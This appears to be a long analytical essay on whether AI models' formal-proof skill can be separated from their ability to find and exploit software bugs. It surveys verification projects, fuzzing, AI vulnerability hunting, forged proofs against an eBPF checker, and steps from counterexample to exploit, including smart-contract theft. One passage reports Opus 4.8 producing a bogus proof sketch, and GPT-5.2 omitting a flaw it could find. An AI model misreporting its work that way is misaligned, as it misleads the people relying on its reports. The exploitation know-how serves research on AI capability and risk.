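The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel. It also uncovered two bugs in what the proof assumed to be correct, one in the official formal description of RISC-V processors and one in the software that translates this description into Lean.

Eleven bugs in 6,657 lines is a fair number for code that generations of students have studied. But companies harden the kernels that run their servers more than anyone hardens a teaching kernel, so the same effort on Linux might find fewer bugs per line. It's also unclear from the bug count how much Claude or the two operating systems experts would have found alone, since Claude wrote the proofs inside a structure the experts had designed for it.

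### Programs for ordinary PCs

RISC-V is convenient for proofs because its instructions are few and simple, but most computers use x86 or ARM processors. Most Linux programs also rely on glibc, a large and heavily optimized version of the standard C library, whereas the Anthropic project used a simpler one called musl. In mid-September 2026, the security company Zellic began working with V12 to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported the first results six weeks later.

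The function "strcmp", which compares two pieces of text, shows how much harder this is. In musl on RISC-V, it is 14 instructions long, with four jumps and one exit. The version that glibc chose for Zellic's processor is 316 instructions long, with 45 jumps and 12 exits. Leip's team had to reason about it because glibc calls it during startup, before the program's own code runs. Before reaching its own code, a plain C program on x86 with glibc goes through about ten times as many distinct instructions as one on RISC-V with musl.

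Using frontier models and expert guidance, the team took six weeks to prove in Lean that whenever one x86 program gets past start-up, it ends in a specified way. The result assumes, among other conditions, a particular processor and a kernel on which requests for memory always succeed. This first step matters here mainly because it covers a small part of ordinary PC software. That weakens one reason to discount the other projects, which is that if AI provers worked only on simplified machines, their skill would have little to do with the software that attackers target.

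### A proof checker with 13 bugs

The clearest example of proving leading to attacking comes from *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), which its researchers present as verification work, not as a test of AI. *Keel* examines eBPF, a part of Linux that lets users load small programs into the kernel. A bad program there could compromise the whole system, so Linux first runs a verifier that checks, among other things, that the program won't misuse memory.

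This verifier is conservative, so it rejects some safe programs. In one example, a program writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, and the second starts at position u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it always fits. But the verifier records only that the second piece's starting position and length are each between 0 and 800. Without the relation between them, it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. The prover similarly had no relation between i and j in the two-counter loop.

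A recent system called BCF addresses this by letting the user supply the missing proof. The kernel outputs the condition it couldn't confirm, an SMT solver outside the kernel produces a step-by-step proof, and a checker inside the kernel verifies each step. The kernel can therefore safely accept proofs from untrusted users, provided that the checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C, is correct.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker while formalizing it. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, and some bugs made the kernel access memory outside its buffers. Worst of all, for certain kinds of proof step, the checker read the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the user had written, without verifying that it followed. A user could therefore "prove" that an unsafe program was safe, and Cai and colleagues demonstrated that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted.

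Formalizing exposed this because proving a checker sound requires showing, for each kind of step, that the conclusion follows from the premises. If the checker doesn't examine a step, this can't be shown, and the proof stops there. A fuzzer that sent random proofs might run for a long time without producing one that was false, well formed and accepted.

Their replacement, Keel, is a checker with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid arguments, never misuses memory and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. On 1,891 test proofs, it accepted everything that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that BCF's had rejected, and it was 1.3 times as fast. The same work produced a way around the existing defense first, and then a better defense.

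### Did the proofs find the bugs?

Finding bugs during a proof doesn't show that the proof was needed to find them. An agent that writes 600,000 lines about a library has to study its code closely, and it might notice the same bugs if simply asked to look for them. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that by November 2 it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had helped find in 680 open-source projects. The proof project covered 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs, so Claude must have helped find most of the 5,087 in other ways.

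Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* comes closer to a comparison. The company develops the blockchain Monad, which orders transactions before executing them. When Monad accepts a transaction from Alice, it checks her balance from three blocks earlier, and she may have spent the money since. Monad therefore reserves 10 MON, the chain's currency, to cover fees. The team set out to prove in Rocq that the fee for every accepted transaction is covered, because a transaction without a covered fee would halt the chain.

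The report discusses four main bugs:

- In the first design, the chain checked only the sender's reserve, even though a transaction from Bob could run code that emptied Alice's account.
- A later design let users change the size of their reserve after a delay. For several blocks after an increase, the chain could accept a transaction that was unable to pay.
- The C++ code that checked reserves read a balance without recording that it depended on the exact value. Since Monad executes transactions in parallel, the balance could change in the meantime. This crashed one node on a test network.
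- Some hashing code used a pointer into one array to read the array next to it. C++ forbids this even when the two sit side by side in memory.

The company later asked several models to review the flawed designs or code, and compared the results with those obtained when a specification or proof was involved.

| Bug | Model | Ordinary review | With formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-only check | Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed | People found it while building a proof in 2025 |
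| Delayed change of reserve | Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed | Found during a proof attempt |
| Delayed change of reserve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed | Found by reading an old proof of another design |
| Delayed change of reserve | GPT-5.4 | Found | No trial reported |
| Delayed change of reserve | Claude Opus 4.8 | Found | No trial reported |
| Balance read in parallel | Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed | Found when asked for a counterexample to the specification |
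| Read across arrays | Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed | The team's C++ proof exposed it |

Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8 each missed a bug in ordinary review but found it with the help of formal methods. This supports the view that attempting a proof helps models find bugs. But Opus 4.8 found by ordinary review the bug that Opus 4.6 had found only by attempting a proof. Formal methods may only have let models find bugs that later models would find without them. Category Labs warns that its sample is too small for firm conclusions, and that later models may have learned about the bug from training data.

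The selection of bugs matters even more, because it favors proofs. The company mostly started from bugs that its formal work had caught, or would have caught, and checked whether a review would catch them too. Proofs might have looked worse if it had started from bugs that reviewers had found. In these reviews, Opus 4.8 did find other problems, including one in a function that nobody had tried to verify.

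The array bug is easy to miss in review because the bytes really were next to each other, so the code looks correct to anyone who pictures the memory. But a C++ compiler is allowed to assume that a program never crosses from one array into the next like this, and to optimize accordingly. Category Labs wrote a small program with the same kind of mistake, in which a loop overwrote the first number of the neighboring array with 0. The function still returned the old value, 123, because the compiler had assumed no such write could happen. Opus 4.8 missed the original bug even though the prompt asked specifically about undefined behavior. A formal proof about C++ code has to justify every memory access under the language's rules, including accesses that look harmless.

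The bug in the parallel code suggests that the specification can matter more than the proof. Opus 4.8 missed the bug in repeated reviews. When the company gave the model a formal specification of the function and asked for a detailed proof sketch, it produced a bogus one. It found the bug only when asked for a counterexample. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly with the delayed change of reserve. It proved a sound design of its own and compared that design with the flawed one without mentioning any flaw. When asked for a counterexample, it found the flaw on the first attempt.

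According to Category Labs, agents sometimes spend days trying to prove something false, then find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. The company now asks for counterexamples first and attempts a proof only when the agents stop finding them. This complicates the argument that skill at verification brings skill at finding bugs. To find the counterexamples, the agents needed to understand a precise claim well enough to refute it, and a model could do that while being poor at writing Rocq proofs.

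In Dan Luu's 2026 trials, asking agents to use formal methods often did little to help them find bugs. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Category Labs' experience, because its engineers had spent more than a year on formal verification and knew which property they cared about. An agent that has to choose its own property may pick one that the buggy program satisfies, so the proof succeeds without revealing the bug.

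In December 2026 Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the simplest worked best, and that the top two were ordinary code review and informal correctness proofs. In an informal proof, the model tries to argue that a program is correct and treats each place where the argument fails as a possible bug.

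The compiler for the programming language Rust is supposed to reject any ordinary program that could misuse memory. Anthropic asked Claude to prove that it does, and Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it, which the compiler had been accepting for more than seven years.

So trying to write a proof can be a good way to find bugs even when no machine checks it. But ordinary review also did well in the same comparison, so it is hard to argue that the bugs in the larger projects needed formal proofs. The bugs most likely to have needed them are in places where a reader has little reason to look, such as a library's behavior on a 20 MB input.

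### What a controlled comparison would need

To separate the effect of proving from the effect of a strong model reading code, researchers would have to give the same model the same code and computing budget, and change only the instructions. At least four conditions seem necessary: ordinary review, review with a specification, a search for counterexamples to that specification, and a full proof attempt. Without the second and third, any advantage of the proof attempt might come from the specification rather than the proving. The budgets should match because a proof attempt can run for days, and a reviewer given as long might find the same bugs.

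Whoever writes the specification must not know where the bugs are, because the specification can then give them away, for example by describing one suspicious function in great detail. The bugs should also be new to the model, so they should be either planted or made public only after its training. Some of the code should have no known bugs, so that a method can't score well by flagging everything. In the Category Labs trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro's unaided review reported bugs that weren't real, and checking such reports takes time.

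The comparison would also need far more than four bugs. If review found 40% of bugs and proof attempts found 60%, a study would need about 95 bugs per method to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, assuming each method gets different bugs. Giving every method the same bugs would normally reduce that number. Each trial should run several times, because a model that misses a bug once may find it on the next attempt.

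Researchers should also record which bugs each method finds, not only how many. Category Labs mentions a formula that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If review finds 40 bugs, proving finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 remain. The formula assumes that a bug found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, obvious bugs are easy for both methods to find, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

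The most useful number for judging whether the two skills can be separated would be the number of bugs that only the proof attempts found, which is ten in this example. Proving would add little to what an attacker could get from a good code reviewer if that number stayed near zero as models improved. If it stayed large, a strong prover would help an attacker find bugs that reviewers miss, even if code review were restricted.

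## Can bugs be found without any ability to prove?

A bug hunter has less to establish than a prover, who must show that a program meets its specification on every input. The bug hunter needs only one input on which the program breaks its specification, and anyone can check that input by running the program. In the project on 123 libraries, the proof for a typical program took around 600,000 lines of Rocq.

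The two also differ in how much they can ignore. A prover has to cover every branch, because skipping even one leaves it without a proof. A bug hunter can skip half the files, never try an input longer than a kilobyte and give up on any loop that looks complicated, and it will miss only the bugs in the parts it skipped.

### Covering too much or too little

Analysis tools simplify the programs they examine, and the kind of simplification determines which mistakes they make. An over-approximation covers everything the program can do and possibly more, as SLAM's abstract models of device drivers did. If this larger set of behaviors contains no errors, neither does the program. But the set may contain errors that can't occur in the program, and when the tool reports one, it raises what Regehr and Livinskii call a false alarm in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*.

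An under-approximation covers only things the program really does, though not all of them. Every error in it is real, so it raises no false alarms, but it can miss errors in the behavior it leaves out.

Each approach has its own logic. Hoare logic, the classic logic of program proofs, uses triples written {P} C {Q}. Such a triple means that if the code C starts in a state satisfying P and finishes, it ends in a state satisfying Q. In 2019 Peter O'Hearn published incorrectness logic, which reverses the requirement. Its triple, [P] C [Q], means that C can reach every state satisfying Q from some state satisfying P. If post(P) is the set of states in which C can end after starting from P, the two definitions are:

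- Hoare triple: post(P) ⊆ Q
- Incorrectness triple: Q ⊆ post(P)

For the one-line program j = 2*i, where i is a whole number from 0 to 9, the Hoare triple {0 ≤ i ≤ 9} j = 2*i {0 ≤ j ≤ 18} is true but imprecise, because it allows j = 7, which never happens. If the next line crashed whenever j was 7, an analyzer that used only this triple would raise a false alarm.

The same statement is false as an incorrectness triple, because the program can't reach j = 7. A true triple is [0 ≤ i ≤ 9] j = 2*i [i = 9 and j = 18]. If the next line writes to position j of a 16-byte buffer, this triple proves there is a bug. Incorrectness logic allows it to leave out the other nine of the ten possible results.

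This freedom matters most for loops. A Hoare proof about the two-counter loop needed the invariant i = j because it had to cover every pass. With incorrectness logic, an analyzer can follow a loop for two or three passes and ignore longer runs, so it needs no invariant. This removes a large part of the work. Li and Song (2026) note in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* that much of the effort in Hoare-style verification goes into writing invariants, preconditions and similar annotations.

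When O'Hearn introduced incorrectness logic, it was unclear whether it could do more than explain existing bug finders. Le, Raad and colleagues showed that it could in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, by building a new analyzer on it that found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The analyzer does prove that a bug exists, but this is much easier than proving that there are none.

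### Why fuzzing works

Fuzzing finds bugs without logical reasoning. A modern fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, picks one, changes a few bytes at random and runs the program on the result. If the changed input runs code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the crash.

Keeping the inputs that reach new code makes fuzzing much faster. Suppose an image decoder rejects any file that doesn't begin with a particular eight bytes. Guessing all eight at once is impractical because there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities. But if the decoder compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes a little more code run, and the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. Each byte has 256 possible values, so about 2,000 changes to the right bytes are enough. Even if most changes land elsewhere in the file, the fuzzer can get past the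 check in seconds without any information about the image format.

Fuzzing struggles when several conditions must hold at once and the code gives no sign of partial progress. It also detects only a narrow range of failures by default. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A fuzzer can check any program for crashes and memory errors, but it can detect a second vote only if someone has written a check for that rule.

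A bug-finding tool can be told what to look for without formal methods. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a bug in Rust's regular-expression library. The pattern ".abb|b" matches the whole of the text "zabb", but an older version of the library returned only the final "b", without crashing. The usual way to catch such a mistake is to compare the program's answers with those of an "oracle", a source of correct answers such as a simpler, slower program for the same task. matklad's fuzzer found a different bug first, then this one. matklad calls the evidence weak because the author already knew about this bug, though the other one was a surprise. The oracle serves as a specification here, and nobody has to prove anything about it.

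### What the AI bug hunters do

In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The seven finalists together found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted in mature open-source projects, and 18 that were already in the code. To get credit for a flaw, a team had to supply an input that triggered it.

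The winning system, Atlantis, was built around fuzzing. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running many fuzzers alongside concolic executors. A concolic executor runs the program on a real input, records the conditions that decided which branches it took, and asks a solver for an input that would take a different branch. Language models helped by writing starting inputs in the right file format, choosing targets, and constructing inputs to trigger bugs in code that the fuzzers reached but could not break. Solvers are also used in verification, but Atlantis used its solver to reach one more path at a time and never tried to show that all paths were safe.

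Big Sleep, a project of Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, gave a language model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python. In 2024 the team showed it recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database, and asked it to look for related unfixed problems. The agent noticed that the code used −1 as a special column number and that one function didn't handle this value and could write outside its buffer. Google then ran a fuzzer on the same code for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. By August 2025 Google had announced 20 vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep. A human expert checked each report before it went out.

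Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 used even less machinery. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put the model in a virtual machine with the source code of open-source projects and ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, and gave it no special instructions for using them. The work produced more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities that survived validation. Some had gone unnoticed for decades, in projects that had already received millions of hours of fuzzing. Three of the cases show how the model worked:

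- In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, Claude tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and got nowhere. It then read the project's history and found an earlier security fix. Another place in the code called the same function and had never received the fix.
- In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, both approaches failed again. Claude searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse and found several calls in a row to "strcat", which joins pieces of text without checking whether the result fits.
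- CGIF, a library for writing GIF images, assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. Claude worked out that an image could fill the compression algorithm's table of symbols and force it to add extra "clear" codes, which can make the output larger than the input and overflow the buffer.

Claude needed only an analogy with an earlier bug to find the one in GhostScript, as Big Sleep did in SQLite. Finding the CGIF bug was closer to verification. Anyone trying to prove that library safe would have to show that the compressed data fits in its buffer, and would get stuck on the same false assumption. But Claude only had to doubt that assumption and find one case where it failed, without justifying any of the library's other assumptions.

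Mozilla has used Claude on Firefox at a larger scale. According to ZenML's *AI-Powered Vulnerability Discovery and Patching at Scale*, Mozilla's count of security flaws reached about 400 in April 2026, about 20 times the previous year's average, and Mozilla credited Claude with finding about two-thirds of them. Most of those flaws were presumably there already, so the increase doesn't mean that Firefox suddenly became worse.

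None of these systems had to prove a program correct to find flaws in it, so removing a model's ability to write formal proofs would leave most of its bug-finding ability intact. That doesn't tell us whether a developer could remove the bug-finding ability and keep the proof skill.

### How often they are wrong

False-alarm rates vary widely, largely depending on whether the system can run the code. In *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, ZeroPath tested the model on 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities. Depending on the prompt and tools, it found between 25.1% and 28.5% of the vulnerabilities, and in the worst case around 60% of the functions had at least one possibly spurious finding. ZeroPath sells AI security scanning, so it has a commercial reason to find that a model alone isn't enough.

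The same model's 112 reports to Firefox were all real. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but one likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic's general procedure keeps only findings that can be confirmed. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory corruption because crashes and memory-checking tools can verify it. They then had Claude remove duplicates and criticize the remaining findings, and people validated those that were left. Checking whether an input crashes a program takes little effort, so a bug hunter can make many bad guesses as long as it tests them before reporting.

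Bug reports are harder to check when the bug doesn't cause a crash. This is a problem for the Python agent mentioned earlier, which, according to Anthropic, works out what code should do from type annotations, documentation, function names and comments. Human reviewers judged that 56% of its reports described valid bugs, and they would have sent 32% of the reports to the maintainers. For the 21 reports that the researchers' scoring system ranked highest, those shares rose to 86% and 81%.

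Newer models seem to check more before they report a bug. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, by the database company Materialize, reports that in limited trials Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6 but raised fewer false alarms, because it investigated end to end whether a bug could really happen. Opus 4.7 also used far more tokens.

The people who receive the reports have noticed the change too. Li and Song cite Linux kernel maintainers who went from getting two or three AI-generated reports a week to between five and ten a day within about two years. Enough of the reports were correct that the project needed more maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool found on most computers, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI scanners had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, even though the project had already fuzzed the code for years.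 Probably a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities.

Scanning now produces candidate vulnerabilities faster than people can review them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidates from six months of scanning, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The unreviewed candidates may include many false alarms, so the total is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities exist. Results on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, are a better sign of progress. Models found under 20% of its vulnerabilities in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

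### Four ways to find a logic bug

Memory errors are easier to find than logic bugs, because tools can detect them in any program. A logic bug produces a wrong answer, so the bug hunter has to know what the right answer is. If proof skill helps with finding any bugs, it ought to help with these, since a prover always works from a statement of what the code should do.

Anthropic's December 2026 comparison, which produced the Rust bug, tested this on 21 known logic bugs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). Nine of the bugs came from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix and allowed it three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. The model succeeded if any input produced different results before and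 after the fix.

In the blind trials, the model had to work out from the code what rule the program was supposed to follow. In the informed trials, the researchers told it the rule. Two of the four methods were agentic code review, in which the model reads the code and looks for mistakes, and the informal correctness proofs described earlier. The other two paired the model with a tool:

- In LLM-assisted fuzzing, the model helps a fuzzer search for bad inputs.
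- In LLM-driven symbolic execution, the model works with an engine that runs the program on symbols instead of concrete values, which lets a solver look for values that reach a bad state.

| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
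| LLM-driven symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 by reading, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

None of the methods involved a machine-checked proof. Symbolic execution, which relied most on formal tools, did badly. In the informed trials, the model found this method's 13 bugs by reading the code, and the symbolic execution engine then confirmed only two of them. In the blind trials, code review found 11 of the 21 bugs and informal proofs found 8, but with so few bugs the difference could easily be chance.

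The difference between blind and informed trials is much larger. When the model knew the rule, informal proofs found all 21 bugs, up from 8, and code review found 20, up from 11. So for about half the bugs, the model could break the rule once it knew it, but couldn't work out the rule unaided. The informed scores probably overstate the model's ability, though, because the researchers already knew which rule each bug broke. Someone starting from scratch would have to consider hundreds of rules that the code obeys.

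Provers and bug hunters both need to know what the code is supposed to do, and for logic bugs, working this out seems to be the hard part. A prover could do without that skill if it were given its specifications, as Claude was in the library project, where the pipeline generated the theorems from existing tests. Such a prover might be bad at finding logic bugs in unfamiliar code. This doesn't apply to memory safety, where the rule is the same for every program and nobody has to infer it.

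General progress in models also mattered a lot. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the bugs have been public since 2016, so newer models' training data may include information about them. The team asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code, to test whether it could recall them. This check is sensible but incomplete, because a model that can't recall a bug on request may still recognize it in the code.

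The methods also found previously unknown bugs. Besides those in the Rust compiler, Claude found flaws in macOS and in Caliptra, an open design for a security chip. Faisal reports more than 100 in Linux's eBPF verifier. Companies without Anthropic's resources have had similar results on a smaller scale. WorkOS's *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) describes a single prompt that found serious logic flaws the company's automated tools and manual reviews had missed.

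The ranking of methods may change with newer models. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu repeated earlier trials in which agents wrote software while following various testing and proof techniques. With GPT-5.6 Sol, almost every technique did worse than letting the agent choose its own. With GPT-6 Astra, many techniques did better than the agent's own choice on a hard task, including the theorem prover ACL2. Luu ran each technique only 25 times on that task and warns against reading much into the order. The agents were writing their own code, not searching other people's code for flaws. Still, a formal tool will look useless if the model is bad at using it, and this may have happened to symbolic execution in Anthropic's test.

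### Specifications without proofs

If the rule is the hard part, a bug hunter should benefit from writing its rules down, even if it never proves them. Luo and colleagues built Code-Augur, a system that does this. Whenever its language model classifies a piece of code as secure, it must also write the assumption behind that judgment as an assertion, a check that stops the program if the assumption is false. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that make the check fail.

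The example comes from Little CMS, a library that converts colors between formats. One part of the library records how many channels each pixel has in the input (three for red, green and blue, say), and another part records how many the color space has. The two numbers must match. A function appears to enforce this, and a model that reads it may well conclude that the code is secure. But the function accepts a wildcard format called PT_ANY without comparing the numbers, so an attacker can supply a color profile in which one number is 13 and the other is 1. The mismatch does no harm until much later, when the library reads 13 channels from a four-byte buffer.

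A fuzzer alone would have to get through both stages to trigger a crash, and a model alone would not recheck the first stage after judging it fine. With the assertion "the two channel counts are equal" in the code, the fuzzer has the easier task of making the counts differ. If it succeeds, the model has evidence that its judgment was wrong.

On two sets of known vulnerabilities, 63 in all, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more than Claude Code and Atlantis, depending on the comparison. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which developers had fixed or confirmed. When an assertion fails, the cause may be a real bug or an assumption that was too strict, and the model has to decide which. Verifiers face the same choice when a proof gets stuck. Code-Augur therefore does a good part of a verifier's work, since it writes specifications, tests them against the program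 and repairs the wrong ones. It doesn't produce a proof, but an attacker doesn't need one to find bugs.

Li and Song's system, NLForge, comes closer to verification. It works through a C program function by function, starting with functions that call no others. For each one, a language model writes a structured summary in ordinary language of what callers must guarantee and what the function does in return. One entry might read "p must not have been previously freed". When the model reaches a function that calls others, it uses their summaries instead of rereading their code. A traditional verifier divides up a program the same way, but in NLForge the model also does the reasoning, and no checker confirms it.

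The test of NLForge used 2,786 tasks from a yearly competition for software verifiers, covering memory errors, memory leaks and integer overflow. 1,266 tasks contained a bug and 1,520 did not. The paper at one point defines a "positive" as a program that satisfies the property, but its scoring and discussion only make sense if a positive is a bug. CPAchecker and Symbiotic are traditional verifiers.

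| Tool | Bugs found | Bugs called safe | False alarms | Safe tasks recognized | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,262 | 4 | 354 | 1,166 | 0 |
| NLForge with GPT-5.4 | 1,101 | 165 | 230 | 1,290 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 1,174 | 0 | 0 | 1,365 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 1,220 | 2 | 0 | 1,263 | 301 |

Sonnet 4.6 missed only four bugs, but it raised a false alarm on 23% of the safe tasks, and on 44% of those with linked lists and similar data structures. A tool that called every program buggy would miss nothing, so missing only four bugs is less impressive than it looks. Li and Song conclude that models can help find bugs but can't yet replace verifiers, which seems right, since a model can be good at suspecting bugs but poor at judging whether code is safe.

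However, the traditional verifier CPAchecker, which is built to give proofs as well as find errors, found 93% of the bugs with no false alarms. On these fairly small programs, a good prover was also very good at finding bugs, as the reduction claim predicts.

Li and Song also tested three models without the summaries, giving each the whole program at once. Across all three models, the summaries raised the number of bugs found from 3,390 to 3,476 and the number of false alarms, added up from the paper's category counts, from 863 to 948. The 86 extra bugs came with 85 extra false alarms, so the gain looks partly like a greater tendency to report bugs. The gain was clearer on tasks drawn from real software such as device drivers. On those tasks, Sonnet 4.6 went from five missed bugs to none with one extra false alarm, and Qwen3.5-27B, a small model that runs on local hardware, went from 44 missed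 bugs to nine with no extra false alarms.

### Can a model that solves problems refute wrong answers?

The evidence so far compares tools and methods. A gap between proving and refuting within one model would be better evidence of whether the skills can be separated. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested something close to this, using incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The model was given the problem and the incorrect program, and had to produce a valid input on which the program gives a wrong answer.

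Suppose the problem asks for the largest sum of one or more consecutive numbers in a list. A program that starts with a best sum of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one works on most lists. But for the list −3, −1, it returns 0 when the right answer is −1.

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, refuted fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, even though it could run code and see the results. Judging by its contest rating, it could have solved up to 48% of the same problems from scratch. This gap makes sense because a solver can choose an approach it understands, while a refuter has to follow someone else's reasoning and find where it fails. But solving a contest problem is very different from proving a program correct, so the gap is only indirect evidence about verification.

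Lahiri's Python test came closer because it measured proving and refuting in one system. Refuting buggy programs was again harder than proving correct ones, but by much less than in the contest study.

Mythos 5 then found an input that exposed each of the 21 logic bugs when it knew which rule was broken. Its task was much like o3-mini's: given a faulty program and a description of correct behavior, it had to find an input on which the two differed. Mythos 5 had easier conditions, with up to 3,000 inputs per bug and a description that pointed toward the mistake, but its programs were far larger than contest entries. The 9% and 100% success rates are therefore not directly comparable, but these results make it hard to argue that current models are unable to refute incorrect programs.

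Sometimes a model can refute a claim but doesn't do so unprompted. In Category Labs' trials, GPT-5.2 proved its own design sound but found the flaw in the other design only when asked for a counterexample. Anyone who looked only at its first answer would have concluded that it could prove but not refute. This gap offers no protection, because an attacker will ask for a counterexample.

A model that proves real code correct but can't find counterexamples, even when asked for them directly and allowed to run the program, would be better evidence for separation. o3-mini met the second condition, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test whether it could prove anything. Lahiri's system could prove programs correct, but it couldn't run them, which may explain some of its failures to confirm bugs.

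## What does an attack need beyond a bug?

A model that refutes a safety claim finds an input that makes a program misbehave, such as n = −1 for the copy routine with the faulty length check. To do harm with it, an attacker has to get that value into a running program, turn the overflow into a useful form of control, get past the defenses around the program, and have a victim and a plan. A proof attempt helps a lot with the start of this sequence but not at all with the end.

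### From a counterexample to harm

If the program always computes the length itself, an attacker can't make n negative, and the bug is harmless. A prover already does something close to this check when it traces a bad value back through the callers. If the value comes from a network packet, the prover has found the path, the value and the false assumption that n is never negative. But it has found them only for the program it worked on. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs start at a fuzz harness, and real applications may call the same library differently. For example, an attacker can't trigger a bug that needs a 20 MB input in a web service that refuses uploads over 10 MB.

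Control is harder to get. Any negative n becomes at least 2,147,483,648 when the routine converts it, so the loop tries to write more than two billion bytes. It will almost certainly reach memory that the program isn't allowed to touch, and the operating system will stop the program. That crash may be enough for an attacker who wants to take a service offline, but it doesn't run any of the attacker's commands. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, not that an attacker could cause harm with it. A solver's counterexample is at best a proof of concept, because the solver looks for any values that make something go wrong, and its formula doesn't favor the ones that would be useful to an attacker.

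Then come the defenses. Operating systems load code and data at random addresses, so an attacker can't predict where anything is. Compilers can place a secret number next to important data and stop the program if the number changes. Browsers run risky code in a sandbox, which limits the damage even after a successful attack. The logic of a proof attempt shows why it helps less here:

- Safe: for every input and every memory layout, the program behaves.
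- Refuted: for some input and some memory layout, it misbehaves.
- Exploited: for some series of inputs and most memory layouts, it does what the attacker wants.

The theorem about each of the 123 libraries covers every memory layout, so one bad layout refutes it. But an exploit has to work on the target's actual layout, which the attacker usually can't see. The two Firefox exploits that Claude Opus 4.6 managed to write also depended on missing defenses. Anthropic acknowledged that they worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox.

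The remaining steps have little to do with program logic. In a study of exploits built from published patches, Anthropic says a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, all of which take time and resources. Attackers also have to know what they want once they are inside.

For some specifications, a counterexample needs little of this to become an attack. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money. If someone tries to prove that nobody can withdraw more from it than they are owed, a counterexample is a series of transactions that steals money. The thief doesn't have to guess a memory layout or escape a sandbox, and the contract is already open to the public. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 such thefts, all reported after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In simulation, Mythos Preview carried out all 12 and took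 $35 million. So a system that proves financial rules is much closer to being an attacker than one that proves memory safety.

### Programming an unintended machine

Thomas Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) offers a theory of how an attacker gets from an overflow to control. It treats a program as an attempt to imitate an ideal machine that has only the states the developer intended. The real computer has vastly more. Dullien sorts the real computer's states into three groups: those that represent a state of the ideal machine, those the program passes through between two such states, and all the others, which Dullien calls weird states. A buffer overflow is one way to enter a weird state.

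After the flaw is triggered, the program may keep running, applying its usual operations to data they were never meant for. Each input the attacker sends then changes memory in a way nobody planned. From the attacker's side, the inputs are instructions and the faulty program is the computer that runs them, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the ideal machine's security rules. A counterexample shows how to trigger the flaw, but writing an exploit also involves choosing a good state to start from beforehand and programming the weird machine afterwards.

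Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each pair a password and a secret. Anyone who sends the right password gets the secret back, and the server deletes the pair. The security rule is that nobody can do better than guessing, so an attacker who has received k answers has at most a k/2³² chance of having seen someone else's secret. Dullien then gives the attacker the unusual power to pause the server once and flip a single bit almost anywhere in its memory.

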